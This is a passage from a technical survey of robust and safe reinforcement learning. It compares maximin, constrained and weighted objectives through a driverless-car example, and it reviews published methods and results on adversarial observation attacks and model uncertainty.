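If we add $\lambda$ times the second reward to the main one and maximise the sum, crossing is worth $1-\lambda$ and staying is worth 0. The agent should always cross if $\lambda<1$ and never cross if $\lambda>1$. If $\lambda=1$, every policy scores the same, including those that break the constraint. No weight makes crossing a quarter of the time the only optimal policy.

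This example needs a budgeted constraint, which allows some violations on average. A hard constraint is easier to build into a reward. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes every policy that ever enters a forbidden state worse than the best policy that never does, if a safe policy exists. So a single reward function can replace a hard safety constraint when there is no attacker. Under attack, the size of the penalty is no longer the only issue.

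### Fast, Guarded and Crawl

Suppose the designers of a driverless car are choosing among three policies, and an attacker can alter the camera image within a fixed limit.

| Policy | Return without an attack | Return under the worst attack | What the car does when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −200 | Crashes |
| Guarded | 90 | 0 | Stops safely |
| Crawl | 40 | 30 | Keeps going, slowly and safely |

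Ordinary training uses only the first column of numbers, where Fast scores highest. Under the maximin objective, Crawl is best because its worst-case return is 30, while the other two have −200 and 0. The separated objective rules out Fast because it crashes under attack. Guarded is then the best choice, with a nominal return of 90 compared with 40 for Crawl.

Designers who find Crawl too slow cannot make the maximin objective choose Guarded by changing the crash penalty. Neither Guarded nor Crawl crashes, so their worst-case returns stay at 0 and 30 whatever the penalty is. If designers raise the penalty until Fast's worst-case return is −20,000, Crawl still wins. If they lower it, Crawl wins until Fast's worst-case return rises above 30, and then Fast wins.

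The maximin objective ranks Crawl above Guarded because Crawl makes 30 points of progress during an attack. In exchange, the designers give up 50 points on every ordinary trip. Whether that trade is sensible depends on how often attacks happen, which the maximin objective does not include.

The maximin objective would pick Guarded if designers changed the reward to credit any trip that stays safe under attack with 100 points, however slow it is. Guarded's worst case would then be its ordinary return of 90, and Crawl's would be 40. But the reward would have to depend on whether an attack is under way as well as on what the car does, which makes this the separated objective in a different notation.

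The numbers in the table make the separated objective look better than it is. If Crawl earned 85 on ordinary trips, the separated objective would still rank Guarded higher, even though Guarded would earn only 5 points more on those trips and 30 fewer under attack. The ranking would be the same if Crawl earned 89 and Guarded's advantage on ordinary trips were only 1 point.

### A weighted radius or a fixed requirement

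Wu and colleagues did not write the separated objective in quite this form. They began with a problem that has no attacker in it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi,\nu_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\pi)\cap U=\varnothing\tag{1}$$

Fast solves this problem, since it crashes only when someone attacks it.

To bring in the attacker, they define a radius $\varepsilon^*(\pi)$ for each policy. This is the largest perturbation budget at which no attack can drive the policy into an unsafe state. If the policy is unsafe even without an attack, they set the radius to zero. (Their certification algorithm, which they tried out on driving tasks, finds budgets at which it can prove a policy safe.) The second problem then puts a weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, on nominal reward and the remaining weight on the radius:

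$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\ \ & \alpha\,R(\pi,\nu_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon^*(\pi)\\
\text{subject to}\ \ & S(\pi,\nu)\cap U=\varnothing\ \text{ for every attack }\nu\text{ within budget }\varepsilon^*(\pi)
\end{aligned}\tag{2}
$$

The constraint in (2) allows exactly the same policies as the constraint in (1), so it adds no protection against attacks. It requires each policy to be safe up to its own radius, which is defined as the largest budget at which that policy is safe. Every policy that is safe without an attack therefore passes, even if its radius is tiny, and every policy that is unsafe without an attack fails, as in (1). Only the second term of the objective favors robustness, and enough extra reward can outweigh that term.

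Suppose that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and that the attacker can change each pixel by up to 4 levels. Fast stays safe up to 1 level, and Guarded and Crawl stay safe up to 16. With $\alpha=0.5$, problem (2) gives these scores:

| Policy | Nominal return | Radius in brightness levels | Score, brightness from 0 to 255 | Score, brightness from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
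| Guarded | 90 | 16 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Crawl | 40 | 16 | 28.0 | 20.0 |

Guarded wins when the designers measure brightness from 0 to 255. Many programs rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which divides every radius by 255. Fast then wins, even though the attacker can make it crash. The cars, the attacker and $\alpha$ are the same in both columns.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums in deep learning. A weight sets the exchange rate between two quantities, often in different units, but doesn't specify the level either will reach. Engineers who want a particular level have to guess a weight, train a network, check the result and guess again. In an experiment the paper reproduces, it took seven training runs to get a network to use 50% of its parameters this way, while a method that works with the constraint directly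 can do it in one.

The alternative is to fix the radius that the policy must have:

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi,\nu_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varepsilon^*(\pi)\ge\varepsilon_0$$

This is the separated objective, with $\varepsilon_0$ as the attacker's budget. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 4 levels, Fast is excluded because its radius is too small, however much extra reward it earns, and Guarded is chosen. The result is the same on any scale, provided the designers convert $\varepsilon_0$ along with the radii.

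A fixed requirement can also select policies that no weight would. Add a fourth policy, Brisk, which earns 93 on ordinary trips and is safe up to exactly 4 levels. It meets the requirement and earns more than Guarded, so it is the best choice against this attacker. In problem (2), with brightness from 0 to 255, Brisk beats Fast only if $3(1-\alpha)>7\alpha$, which means $\alpha<0.3$. It beats Guarded only if $3\alpha>12(1-\alpha)$, which means $\alpha>0.8$. No $\alpha$ satisfies both conditions, even if brightness is rescaled, because Brisk lies below the straight line from Fast to Guarded on a plot of reward against radius. A weighted sum is always higher at one of the line's ends than at a point below the line.

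Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a simple problem, which is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ no larger than some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where $\sin x$ equals the limit. Minimising $\cos x+c\sin x$ instead always gives an endpoint of the interval, whatever the weight $c$.

Their point about accountability also applies well to safety. A regulator can check the claim that "this car is safe against changes of up to 4 brightness levels", and a company that wants to weaken it has to do so openly. Lowering the weight on the radius also weakens the protection, but it can look like routine tuning.

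An advantage of Problem (2) is that nobody needs to know the attacker's budget. It also has candidates to rank whenever some policy is safe without an attack, whereas a requirement of 4 levels may be impossible to meet. Ramirez and colleagues accept weighted sums where a quantity is a preference and nobody has set a firm requirement. Designers who are exploring what they would give up for robustness are in that position. But Wu and colleagues hold that safety matters far more than efficiency during an attack, and someone who believes this should not let 10 points of ordinary reward make up for a crash. Their premises support the fixed requirement better than they support (2).

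A fixed requirement is much easier to write down than to enforce on a neural network. Designers enforce it with special training methods and run-time safety filters.

### Writing down the unsafe set

All of this assumes someone can say which states are unsafe. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked at the standards for automated driving, including ISO 26262 and SOTIF, and found no definition of safety that a designer could put into a reward function or an objective. If the standards bodies have not produced such a definition, a research team's list of unsafe states is likely to have gaps.

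Wu and colleagues reply that a crash is easy to recognise. Their constraint also shortens the list of unsafe states, because it covers every state the car passes through and designers need not work out which ones lead to a crash. For example, they need not list being ten metres from a wall at motorway speed, since the car will soon hit the wall and enter the unsafe set, as long as the horizon extends past the impact.

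The maximin objective has the same problem. To penalise crashes in a reward function, a designer must define what counts as a crash and decide how large a penalty each one should carry, while specifying an unsafe set requires only the definition.

This seems right for collisions but less convincing for harms that come in degrees. The review describes reward functions that penalise a collision more heavily at higher speed. A single unsafe set cannot do this, because a scraped bumper is either in the set along with a fatal crash or outside it. The review also criticises plain collision penalties for treating a near miss the same as a cautious trip, and an unsafe set that contains only collisions has the same fault.

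Gaps in the list of unsafe behaviour also matter more under the separated objective. Suppose the designers forget to list driving on the pavement as unsafe, but their reward function happens to penalise it. The maximin objective would still count the penalty when the car is under attack, and the separated objective would not.

### When stopping does harm

Guarded's score under attack depends on the assumption that a stopped car is harmless. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Baidu stopped in the middle of the road across Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press article written a hundred days later, puts the number at 80 to 100, and the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu gives at least 100. According to 凤凰网科技, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. The stopped cars caused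 heavy congestion on the ring roads and several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

Nobody has suggested that this was an attack, and the cause is still not entirely clear. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that police preliminarily found a system failure and that Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause by early September. But someone able to cut the same connection could presumably have caused the same jam. If a whole fleet stops whenever it detects interference, an attacker who only wants disruption can cause it by triggering the stop.

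Even a single stationary car can be dangerous in the wrong place. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of their cars interfering with emergency services. Its examples included cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

The natural reply is to add standing still in a live traffic lane to the unsafe set. Guarded would then fail the constraint, and the designers would need a policy that reaches the roadside before it stops. China's regulators seem to be moving in this direction. 凤凰网科技 describes a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, that requires a car to use its own systems to carry out a reasonable control strategy when it loses its connection or remote help fails.

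This answer is incomplete, though, because a larger unsafe set is harder to avoid. A car with an unreliable camera feed may be unable to find the roadside, and if no policy can stay out of the unsafe set, the separated problem has no solution. Designers could switch to a budgeted constraint, which caps total harm and counts a crash much more heavily than a blocked lane. They would then be weighting different harms again, as they would in a reward function, but those weights would at least be separate from the reward for progress.

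### When the attack lasts

The separated objective doesn't count what a policy achieves during an attack, which is easy to accept if the attack lasts a few seconds. But suppose someone jams the sensors along a route for a month, during which the car would have made 300 trips. Guarded earns nothing that month and Crawl earns 9,000. A taxi company would lose income, but if the policy ran a water pump or an ambulance service, a month of safe inactivity would be a disaster.

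Wu and colleagues can reply that attacks are rare, as they assume, but attacks that seldom begin may still fill much of the system's working life if each lasts a month. A better reply is that people will step in. The policy then has to keep everyone safe only until an engineer fixes the fault or a driver takes over, and efficiency in the meantime matters little. This reply is weaker the longer help takes to arrive.

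An experiment in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of what the separated objective can lose when the disturbance is permanent. They trained simulated robots whose bodies might differ from the nominal design, for example with a longer torso or a heavier pole to balance, and compared two objectives. The first, RC, maximises nominal return while keeping the worst-case total cost of violations below a threshold, so it is a separated objective with a budgeted constraint. The second, R3C, has the same constraint but maximises worst-case return. They trained each policy on three variations of the robot and then tested it on nine or ten new ones.

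Mankowitz and colleagues built both objectives into two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The table gives average returns, out of a possible 1,000, over the new variations of six tasks.

| Learning algorithm | Objective | Return | Average cost above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | RC (separated) | 684 | 0.11 |
| D4PG | R3C (worst-case return as well) | 734 | 0.10 |
| DMPO | RC (separated) | 674 | 0.12 |
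| DMPO | R3C (worst-case return as well) | 752 | 0.10 |

R3C collected more reward with both algorithms and came at least as close to meeting the constraint. The gaps in return, 50 and 78 points, are about as large as the spread Mankowitz and colleagues report for each figure, so they are suggestive at best. The averages also cover only altered robots. An alteration such as a longer torso is present on every run, whereas the car Wu and colleagues have in mind almost never meets an attacker. Mankowitz and colleagues recommend RC for systems in which disturbances threaten the constraint much more than they threaten the return.

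Later work has also tried to protect both reward and safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) distinguishes attacks on safety from attacks on performance and trains one policy to withstand both. Where the system can be kept safe against the worst attack, the policy maximises worst-case reward subject to staying safe. Elsewhere, it limits the damage by copying a second policy trained only for safety. *TCRL* (2026) addresses attacks whose successive perturbations depend on one another. It estimates the worst-case safety cost without building an attacker and adds a separate defence for reward.

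Among the three original policies, protecting worst-case reward as well as safety lowers ordinary reward. Guarded and Crawl are both safe, but Crawl has the higher worst-case return, so R3C and the dual approach would both select Crawl and lose 50 points on every ordinary trip. As a milder change, the designers could take all the safe policies whose nominal return is within 5 points of the best and choose the one that earns the most under attack. They would keep Guarded when Crawl earns 40 on ordinary trips, but switch to Crawl if it earned 85.

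## Compromises between the two goals, and what robustness costs when nobody attacks

In the maximin objective, the nominal model is just one member of the uncertainty set, even though it is usually the designers' best guess and may be close to the truth. In 2006, Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed including both nominal and worst-case return in the objective. They believed this was the first attempt to deal with the pessimism of robust MDPs.

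### A weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return

Write $R_0(\pi)$ for a policy's nominal return and $R_{\text{wc}}(\pi)$ for its worst-case return. Xu and Mannor maximise

$$w\,R_0(\pi)+(1-w)\,R_{\text{wc}}(\pi)$$

for a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Setting $w=0$ gives the maximin objective, and $w=1$ gives ordinary training.

With $w=0.5$, the three driving policies from the previous section score −50 (Fast), 45 (Guarded) and 35 (Crawl). Guarded scores highest for every $w$ between 0.375 and about 0.95, whereas the maximin objective would not choose it under any crash penalty. If Crawl earned 85 on ordinary trips instead of 40, it would score 57.5 at $w=0.5$ and beat Guarded. The weighted sum therefore avoids a problem with the separated objective, which let a tiny advantage on ordinary trips outweigh a large one under attack.

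Designers still have to pick $w$, and Xu and Mannor doubted that anyone has a good way to do this in advance. They therefore computed the best policy for every weight, so that designers could choose after seeing all the results. These policies trace the Pareto curve, which shows the highest nominal return available at each level of worst-case return.

The previous section's policy Brisk was the best choice under a fixed safety requirement, but no weight selected it. Xu and Mannor proved that this cannot happen when the tradeoff is between nominal and worst-case return and only the rewards are uncertain. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. Its nominal return is the average of theirs. Its worst-case return is at least the average of their worst cases, because no choice of rewards can push either policy below its own worst case. Every policy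 on the tradeoff curve is therefore optimal for some weight. A certified radius doesn't average this way, because a coin toss between Fast and Guarded is only as safe as Fast.

By the same argument, the nominal return lost for each unit of worst-case return gained changes along the curve. It is smallest near the best nominal policy and largest near the maximin policy.

Xu and Mannor computed the curve using the fact that errors in the rewards do not change where the agent goes. A policy's return is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy uses that pair. The nominal and worst-case returns share these counts and differ only in the rewards. For a given weight $w$, finding the best counts is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function over a region with flat sides, and some corner of the region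 is always a solution. Changing $w$ changes the function but not the region, so the algorithm can start at one end of the range of weights and move between neighbouring corners, covering every weight in finitely many steps. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Xu and Mannor say the method works well in practice.

The method was tested on a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator can replace the machine at a known cost or keep running it, in which case it may deteriorate by one level. A machine at level $h$ of $n$ has a nominal running cost of $\sqrt{h-1}$, and the true cost can differ from this by up to $2h/n$, so a more worn machine is more expensive and less predictable. The policy with the lowest nominal cost has an expected cost of 16.79 under the nominal values and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost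 reduces that figure to 25.68 but has a nominal cost of 18.76. The operator can therefore save 3.60 in the worst case by paying 1.97 more in the nominal case, or choose a policy between these two.

Xu and Mannor also drew random running costs 300 times for each policy on the curve. The policies near the nominal end had the lowest average cost, but they did worse on measures that penalise very expensive runs more heavily. The nominal costs in this test equalled the average costs, so even an operator whose model is right on average may want some protection if very expensive runs are harmful enough.

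### Why the best action can depend on the past

Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to handle because they change where the agent goes, so the two returns no longer share the same counts. Xu and Mannor showed the consequence in a small example with five states and four possible final rewards.

The agent starts in $s_1$ and moves to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with equal probability. From $s_3$ it always goes to $s_5$. From $s_2$ it goes to $s_4$ and receives a reward of 10 in the nominal model, but Nature can send it to $s_5$ instead. The agent makes its only decision in $s_5$, where it can take a sure reward of 5 or gamble. The gamble gives a reward of 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The table shows three rules for $s_5$ and the sum of the two returns for each. This sum ranks the rules in the same order as $w=0.5$ does.

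| Rule in $s_5$ | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure reward | 7.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Always gamble | 9.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Take the sure reward after $s_2$, gamble after $s_3$ | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The third rule is the best, and no rule based only on the current state can match it. An agent can reach $s_5$ through $s_2$ only under the worst-case model, so its choice there affects only the worst-case return, to which the sure reward adds 5 and gambling adds 4. If it came through $s_3$, it could be in $s_5$ under either model, so gambling adds $8+4=12$ to the two returns combined, while the sure reward adds $5+5=10$.

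In general, let $p_0(h)$ and $p_*(h)$ be the probabilities of the agent's history $h$ under the nominal model and the worst model. Let $V_0$ and $V_*$ be the returns that an action promises from that point on under each model. With the worst model fixed, the agent should pick the action with the highest value of

$$w\,p_0(h)\,V_0+(1-w)\,p_*(h)\,V_*$$

An ordinary MDP has only one model, so the probability of the history multiplies every option equally and drops out of the comparison. With two models, the comparison depends on the ratio of $p_0(h)$ to $p_*(h)$, which varies with the history $h$. Bellman's recursion therefore cannot be applied state by state, because it assigns each state a single value regardless of the history.

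The agent sensibly takes risks while events fit the nominal model and becomes cautious once it has evidence of interference. Guarded similarly drives normally until an attack and then stops. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, and Xu and Mannor concluded that finding the best policy may be intractable in general.

### Choosing among policies with the same worst case

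Several policies can tie for the highest worst-case return, so choosing among them can raise nominal return without lowering the worst case. For problems with a finite list of models, Grand-Clément proves that no policy does strictly better than a maximin policy under every model, though another policy may do better under some models and no worse under the rest. At least one maximin policy can't be improved on in this way, but an algorithm that considers only the worst case won't necessarily pick it.

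Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a rule for choosing a policy. One policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every model in the uncertainty set and higher under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues look for a policy that is both maximin-optimal and best-effort, and prove that one always exists for s-rectangular uncertainty sets.

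In their example, the agent earns 1 for each step it begins in the second of two states and nothing in the first, where it starts. From the first state, action $a_1$ succeeds in reaching the second with probability $\xi$ and action $a_2$ with probability $2\xi$. Nature picks $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5. From the second state, the agent falls back to the first half the time. If $\xi=0$, neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero and all of them are maximin-optimal. For any other $\xi$, the agent should always take $a_2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=0.1$, this gives a return of about 2.47, compared with 1.41 for always taking $a_1$. With $\xi=0.5$, the returns are 6.21 and 4.5. Always taking $a_2$ is therefore the only best-effort policy. (In the paper's notation this is $\beta=0$. One figure caption has $\beta=1$, but the text and the calculations show that this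 is a slip.)

Their algorithm begins with robust value iteration and keeps every action that ties for the highest worst-case return. If more than one policy remains, it runs value iteration again on those policies under the most favourable transition probabilities. If policies still tie, it compares how quickly each one's return changes as the model moves from the worst case toward the best case and back.

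Abate and colleagues tested the method on a slippery grid, where the agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The agent had two actions for each direction. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other had a probability that could be lower but not higher. The two actions tie in the worst case, but only the one that might slip less is best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, largely kept whichever action came first in the file. It chose the best-effort action in 85% to 90% of states when that action came first, but in only 21% to 23% when it came second. The extra run of value iteration raised the figure to 100% every time. On the largest grid, with 10,000 states, it added about six seconds to a run of roughly 50 seconds.

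Since the refinement adds little computation and gives up no worst-case return, a designer who wants a maximin policy has little reason to skip it. But it only breaks exact ties. If one policy has a worst-case return of 30 and another has 29.9, the first is still chosen, even if the second earns twice as much in every other model. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work. The refinement also gives the nominal model no special weight, so designers who trust that model could instead pick the tied policy with the highest nominal return.

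### A limit on the return lost under attack

Another compromise is to maximise nominal return and set a limit on what an attack may take away. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to neural networks whose inputs an attacker can alter. One version of their problem is

$$\max_\pi\ R_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_0(\pi)-R_{\text{wc}}(\pi)\le\Delta$$

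where $\Delta$ is a fraction $\eta$ of the current policy's nominal return. With $\eta=0.2$, for example, an attack may cost the agent at most 20% of its return.

This resembles the separated objective, but a limit on lost return can select a different policy. Guarded loses all 90 of its points under attack, and Crawl loses 10 of its 40. With $\eta=0.5$, Crawl is the only one of the three driving policies that qualifies. Guarded would be chosen if the limit were instead a worst-case return of at least zero, which Andam and colleagues' framework also allows.

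Older methods such as WocaR-RL give their robustness terms fixed weights, whereas Andam and colleagues adjust the weight during training. If $C(\pi)$ is an estimate of the return lost under attack, they update the weight $\lambda$ after each batch of experience by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(C(\pi)-\Delta)\}$$

where $\rho$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the estimated loss exceeds the limit and falls once it is below. This is the standard Lagrangian method for constrained problems, and $\lambda$ is called the multiplier.

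The difficult part is estimating the loss, since nobody can compute the worst attack on a large network exactly. Andam and colleagues derive upper bounds instead. The simplest is

$$R_0(\pi)-R_{\text{wc}}(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $D$ is the average amount, between 0 and 1, by which an attack can shift the policy's action probabilities. The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the constant in front of $D$ is 20,000, but no policy can earn more than 100. An attack would have to shift the probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average before the bound ruled anything out.

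For training, Andam and colleagues therefore replace $r_{\max}$ with the largest reward in recent data, leave out terms that account for changes between successive policies, and rescale the gradients so that the penalty does not outweigh the reward. These changes keep training stable, but the method then aims to meet the limit without guaranteeing it.

They call the approach RaC ("robustness as a constraint") and tested three variants. RaC-SA uses the bound above, which is closely related to the smoothness penalty (SA) that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020. RaC-Radial uses a bound based on Radial, a 2021 method that trains on the worst action probabilities an attack could produce. RaC-Mono requires that worst-case return never fall from one update to the next, and its bound resembles the loss in WocaR-RL.

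Andam and colleagues tested each method on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers from three families and ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes. Earlier work had used 30 to 216 attackers. Each method took about 1,382 hours of processor time per robot. The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return across the three families of attack.

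| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
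| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

A RaC method has the highest return under attack on each robot. Compared with SA on Walker2d, RaC-SA raised return under attack from 401 to 3,866 and reduced nominal return by only 6%. But RaC does not always help. On Hopper, RaC-SA did slightly worse than SA under attack, and its nominal return was more than a third lower. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial did worse than Radial under attack, though its nominal return was much higher.

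Some of the improvement also comes from a smoothness term like SA's, which RaC-Radial and RaC-Mono both include, rather than from adjusting the weight. It is therefore fairer to compare them with the older methods plus SA. In that comparison, RaC-Radial does better on Hopper and Walker2d but worse on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono is slightly better on HalfCheetah, about equal on Hopper and far worse on Walker2d.

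The agents' losses under attack also did not stay close to their limits. With a 50% limit on HalfCheetah, RaC-SA lost only 4% of its return. With a 20% limit on Hopper, it lost 53%. The limit applies to discounted return during training and the tests measured total reward per episode, so the figures need not match exactly, but 53% is far above 20%. Tightening the limit did not reliably help either. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return under one family of attacks was 4,680 with a 20% limit and 888 with a 10% limit. In practice, engineers have to tune $\eta$, much like the weight it replaced. A designer who needs the loss to stay below 20% would have to test for it after training.

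### Weaker attacks during training

The methods so far change what the agent optimises. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead limits how much damage the attacker may do during training. In its example, an agent crosses a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can distort almost everything the agent sees and the agent can still recover. The same distortion on the bridge makes the crossing impossible, so the agent fails every time and learns nothing. If there is another route, the agent should learn to take it, but if the bridge is the only route, the attack has to be weaker there.

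The method sets the strength of the attack separately in each situation. Let $Q_0$ be the best return available after an action when there is no attack, and $Q_{\text{wc}}$ the best return available under the strongest attack. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve at least

$$Q_{\text{wc}}+\alpha\,(Q_0-Q_{\text{wc}})$$

With $Q_0=100$, $Q_{\text{wc}}=20$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a return of at least 68. Setting $\alpha=0$ allows the full worst case, and $\alpha=1$ rules out any attack that does lasting harm.

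The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much nominal return the agent will give up for safety from attack. When the attacker uses its full strength, the agent switches to a safer action if the gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in nominal return. For each point of nominal return lost, the worst-case return must therefore rise by more than 1.5 points at $\alpha=0.6$, but only by more than about 0.43 points at $\alpha=0.3$. Xu and Mannor's weighted sum with $w=\alpha$ makes the same trade-off, but between whole policies rather than individual actions. Blending the values of individual actions runs into a similar obstacle to the weighted sum. The blended values generally do not satisfy Bellman's equation for any real decision problem, so value iteration based on them has weaker guarantees than the standard version.

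The size of the uncertainty set matters as well as $\alpha$. If the strongest attack removes all reward everywhere, $Q_{\text{wc}}$ is the same for every action, so the safer route has no worst-case advantage. The agent keeps its nominal route and only learns to recover from disturbances. To make it choose safer routes, designers need a smaller set, in which some actions keep more reward under attack than others. In a small grid with dangerous cells, standard robust value iteration made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With the $\alpha=0.3$ version, the agent reached the goal.

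For neural networks, the method trains a critic to predict return at different attack strengths and uses the strongest attack that the critic predicts will leave enough reward. The experiments started from a trained HalfCheetah agent and continued its training under attacks on its observations. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained against a single attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained against random strengths were robust over a wider range, but the agent with $\alpha=0.6$ earned more than they did at every strength tested and had a higher nominal return.

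That result suggests that poorly chosen attacks during training cause some of the usual loss in nominal return, and that designers could avoid that part of the loss. But the evidence comes from only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and the main comparison used an attack that follows the gradient of the agent's own networks. Andam and colleagues' trained attackers would be a harder test.

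### When robustness is expensive

Small errors in the model should reduce reward only slightly. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that maximise their average reward per step. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the allowed error in the model and $H_0$ a constant that depends on the problem. The best worst-case average reward is then at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best nominal one. A maximin policy earns at least its worst-case reward in the nominal model, so it loses at most $\sigma H_0$ there. Some nominally optimal policy also has a worst-case reward within $\sigma H_0$ of the best achievable. If $\sigma H_0$ is too small to matter, ordinary training can already give a good enough policy.

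A small $\sigma$ is not enough if the constant is large. In the long corridor example from the section on maximin, tiny errors added up to a large loss.

Goyal and Grand-Clement measured how much reward robustness sacrifices in two problems where the transition probabilities might be wrong. The first is another machine that wears out, with ten states and a choice between repairing it and leaving it alone. The second is a patient whose doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. Higher doses earn less reward because they are more invasive, and death ends all reward. In both, they compared their factor model, which links errors across states, with an s-rectangular set, which treats each state's errors separately.

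The next table compares these results with those of Xu and Mannor and of Andam and colleagues. Each figure is a percentage of the best nominal return, or of the lowest nominal cost in Xu and Mannor's problem. The rows from Goyal and Grand-Clement allow errors of up to 0.09 in a single probability. The rows for robots compare the method that had the highest nominal return with the one that had the highest return under attack.

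| Problem | Nominal return given up | Worst-case return gained |
|---|---|---|
| Machine repair, factor model | 0% | 0% |
| Machine repair, s-rectangular set | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Drug dose, factor model | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Drug dose, s-rectangular set | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Xu and Mannor's machine | 11.7% | 21.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 15.6% | 18.2% |
| Hopper | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Walker2d | 12.8% | 69.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. All eight methods in the robot tests train for robustness in some way, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward robust training loses relative to ordinary training. Andam and colleagues also reported the best agent from a large search for each method, and returns under attack varied widely between episodes. But the differences between problems are large enough to be informative.

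Robustness reduced nominal performance only slightly in the machine repair problem because the ordinary policy was already close to the best worst-case policy. With the factor model, the two policies were identical. The s-rectangular set led to a slightly different policy that lost more performance in the nominal model than it gained in the worst case.

In the drug problem, the ordinary policy's worst-case return was only 36% of its nominal return with the factor model and 32% with the s-rectangular set. The robust policies raised these figures only to 37% and 39%, and gave up 7% to 10% of nominal return to do so. Every dosing policy does poorly when the transition probabilities are that bad. A steep fall under attack therefore justifies robust training only if another policy can avoid much of the loss. This was possible on Walker2d, where one method collapsed under attack and another kept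 most of its return while giving up a modest amount of nominal return.

The return lost to robustness also depends on what the designers allow Nature to do. When Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the drug policies on random models with independent errors of up to 0.09, the policy for the factor model averaged 74% of the best nominal return and the policy for the s-rectangular set averaged 65%. The s-rectangular policy had the larger gain in its own worst case, but it gave up return to protect against combinations of errors that rarely occur by chance. That extra caution makes more sense against a deliberate attacker, who could seek out exactly those combinations, than against random errors.

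All of these figures measure return. None of the methods in this section defines unsafe states or separately limits accidents, so ten points lost to a delay count the same as ten points lost to a collision. Even the explicit constraint in the RaC methods limits how much reward an attack can remove, regardless of how the agent loses it.

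## Whether protecting reward also protects safety

Testing whether protecting reward also protects safety requires recording reward and safety violations separately. Liu and colleagues did this in their 2022 study of attacks on safe reinforcement learning. Some attacks made agents that had learned to respect a budgeted safety constraint violate it constantly, while their reward stayed the same or rose.

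### Tempting policies

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the expected cost of violations within the threshold $\kappa$. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it has a higher reward than $\pi^*$. Every tempting policy exceeds the threshold, because $\pi^*$ has the highest reward of any policy within it. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. Otherwise, designers can ignore the cost and just maximise reward.

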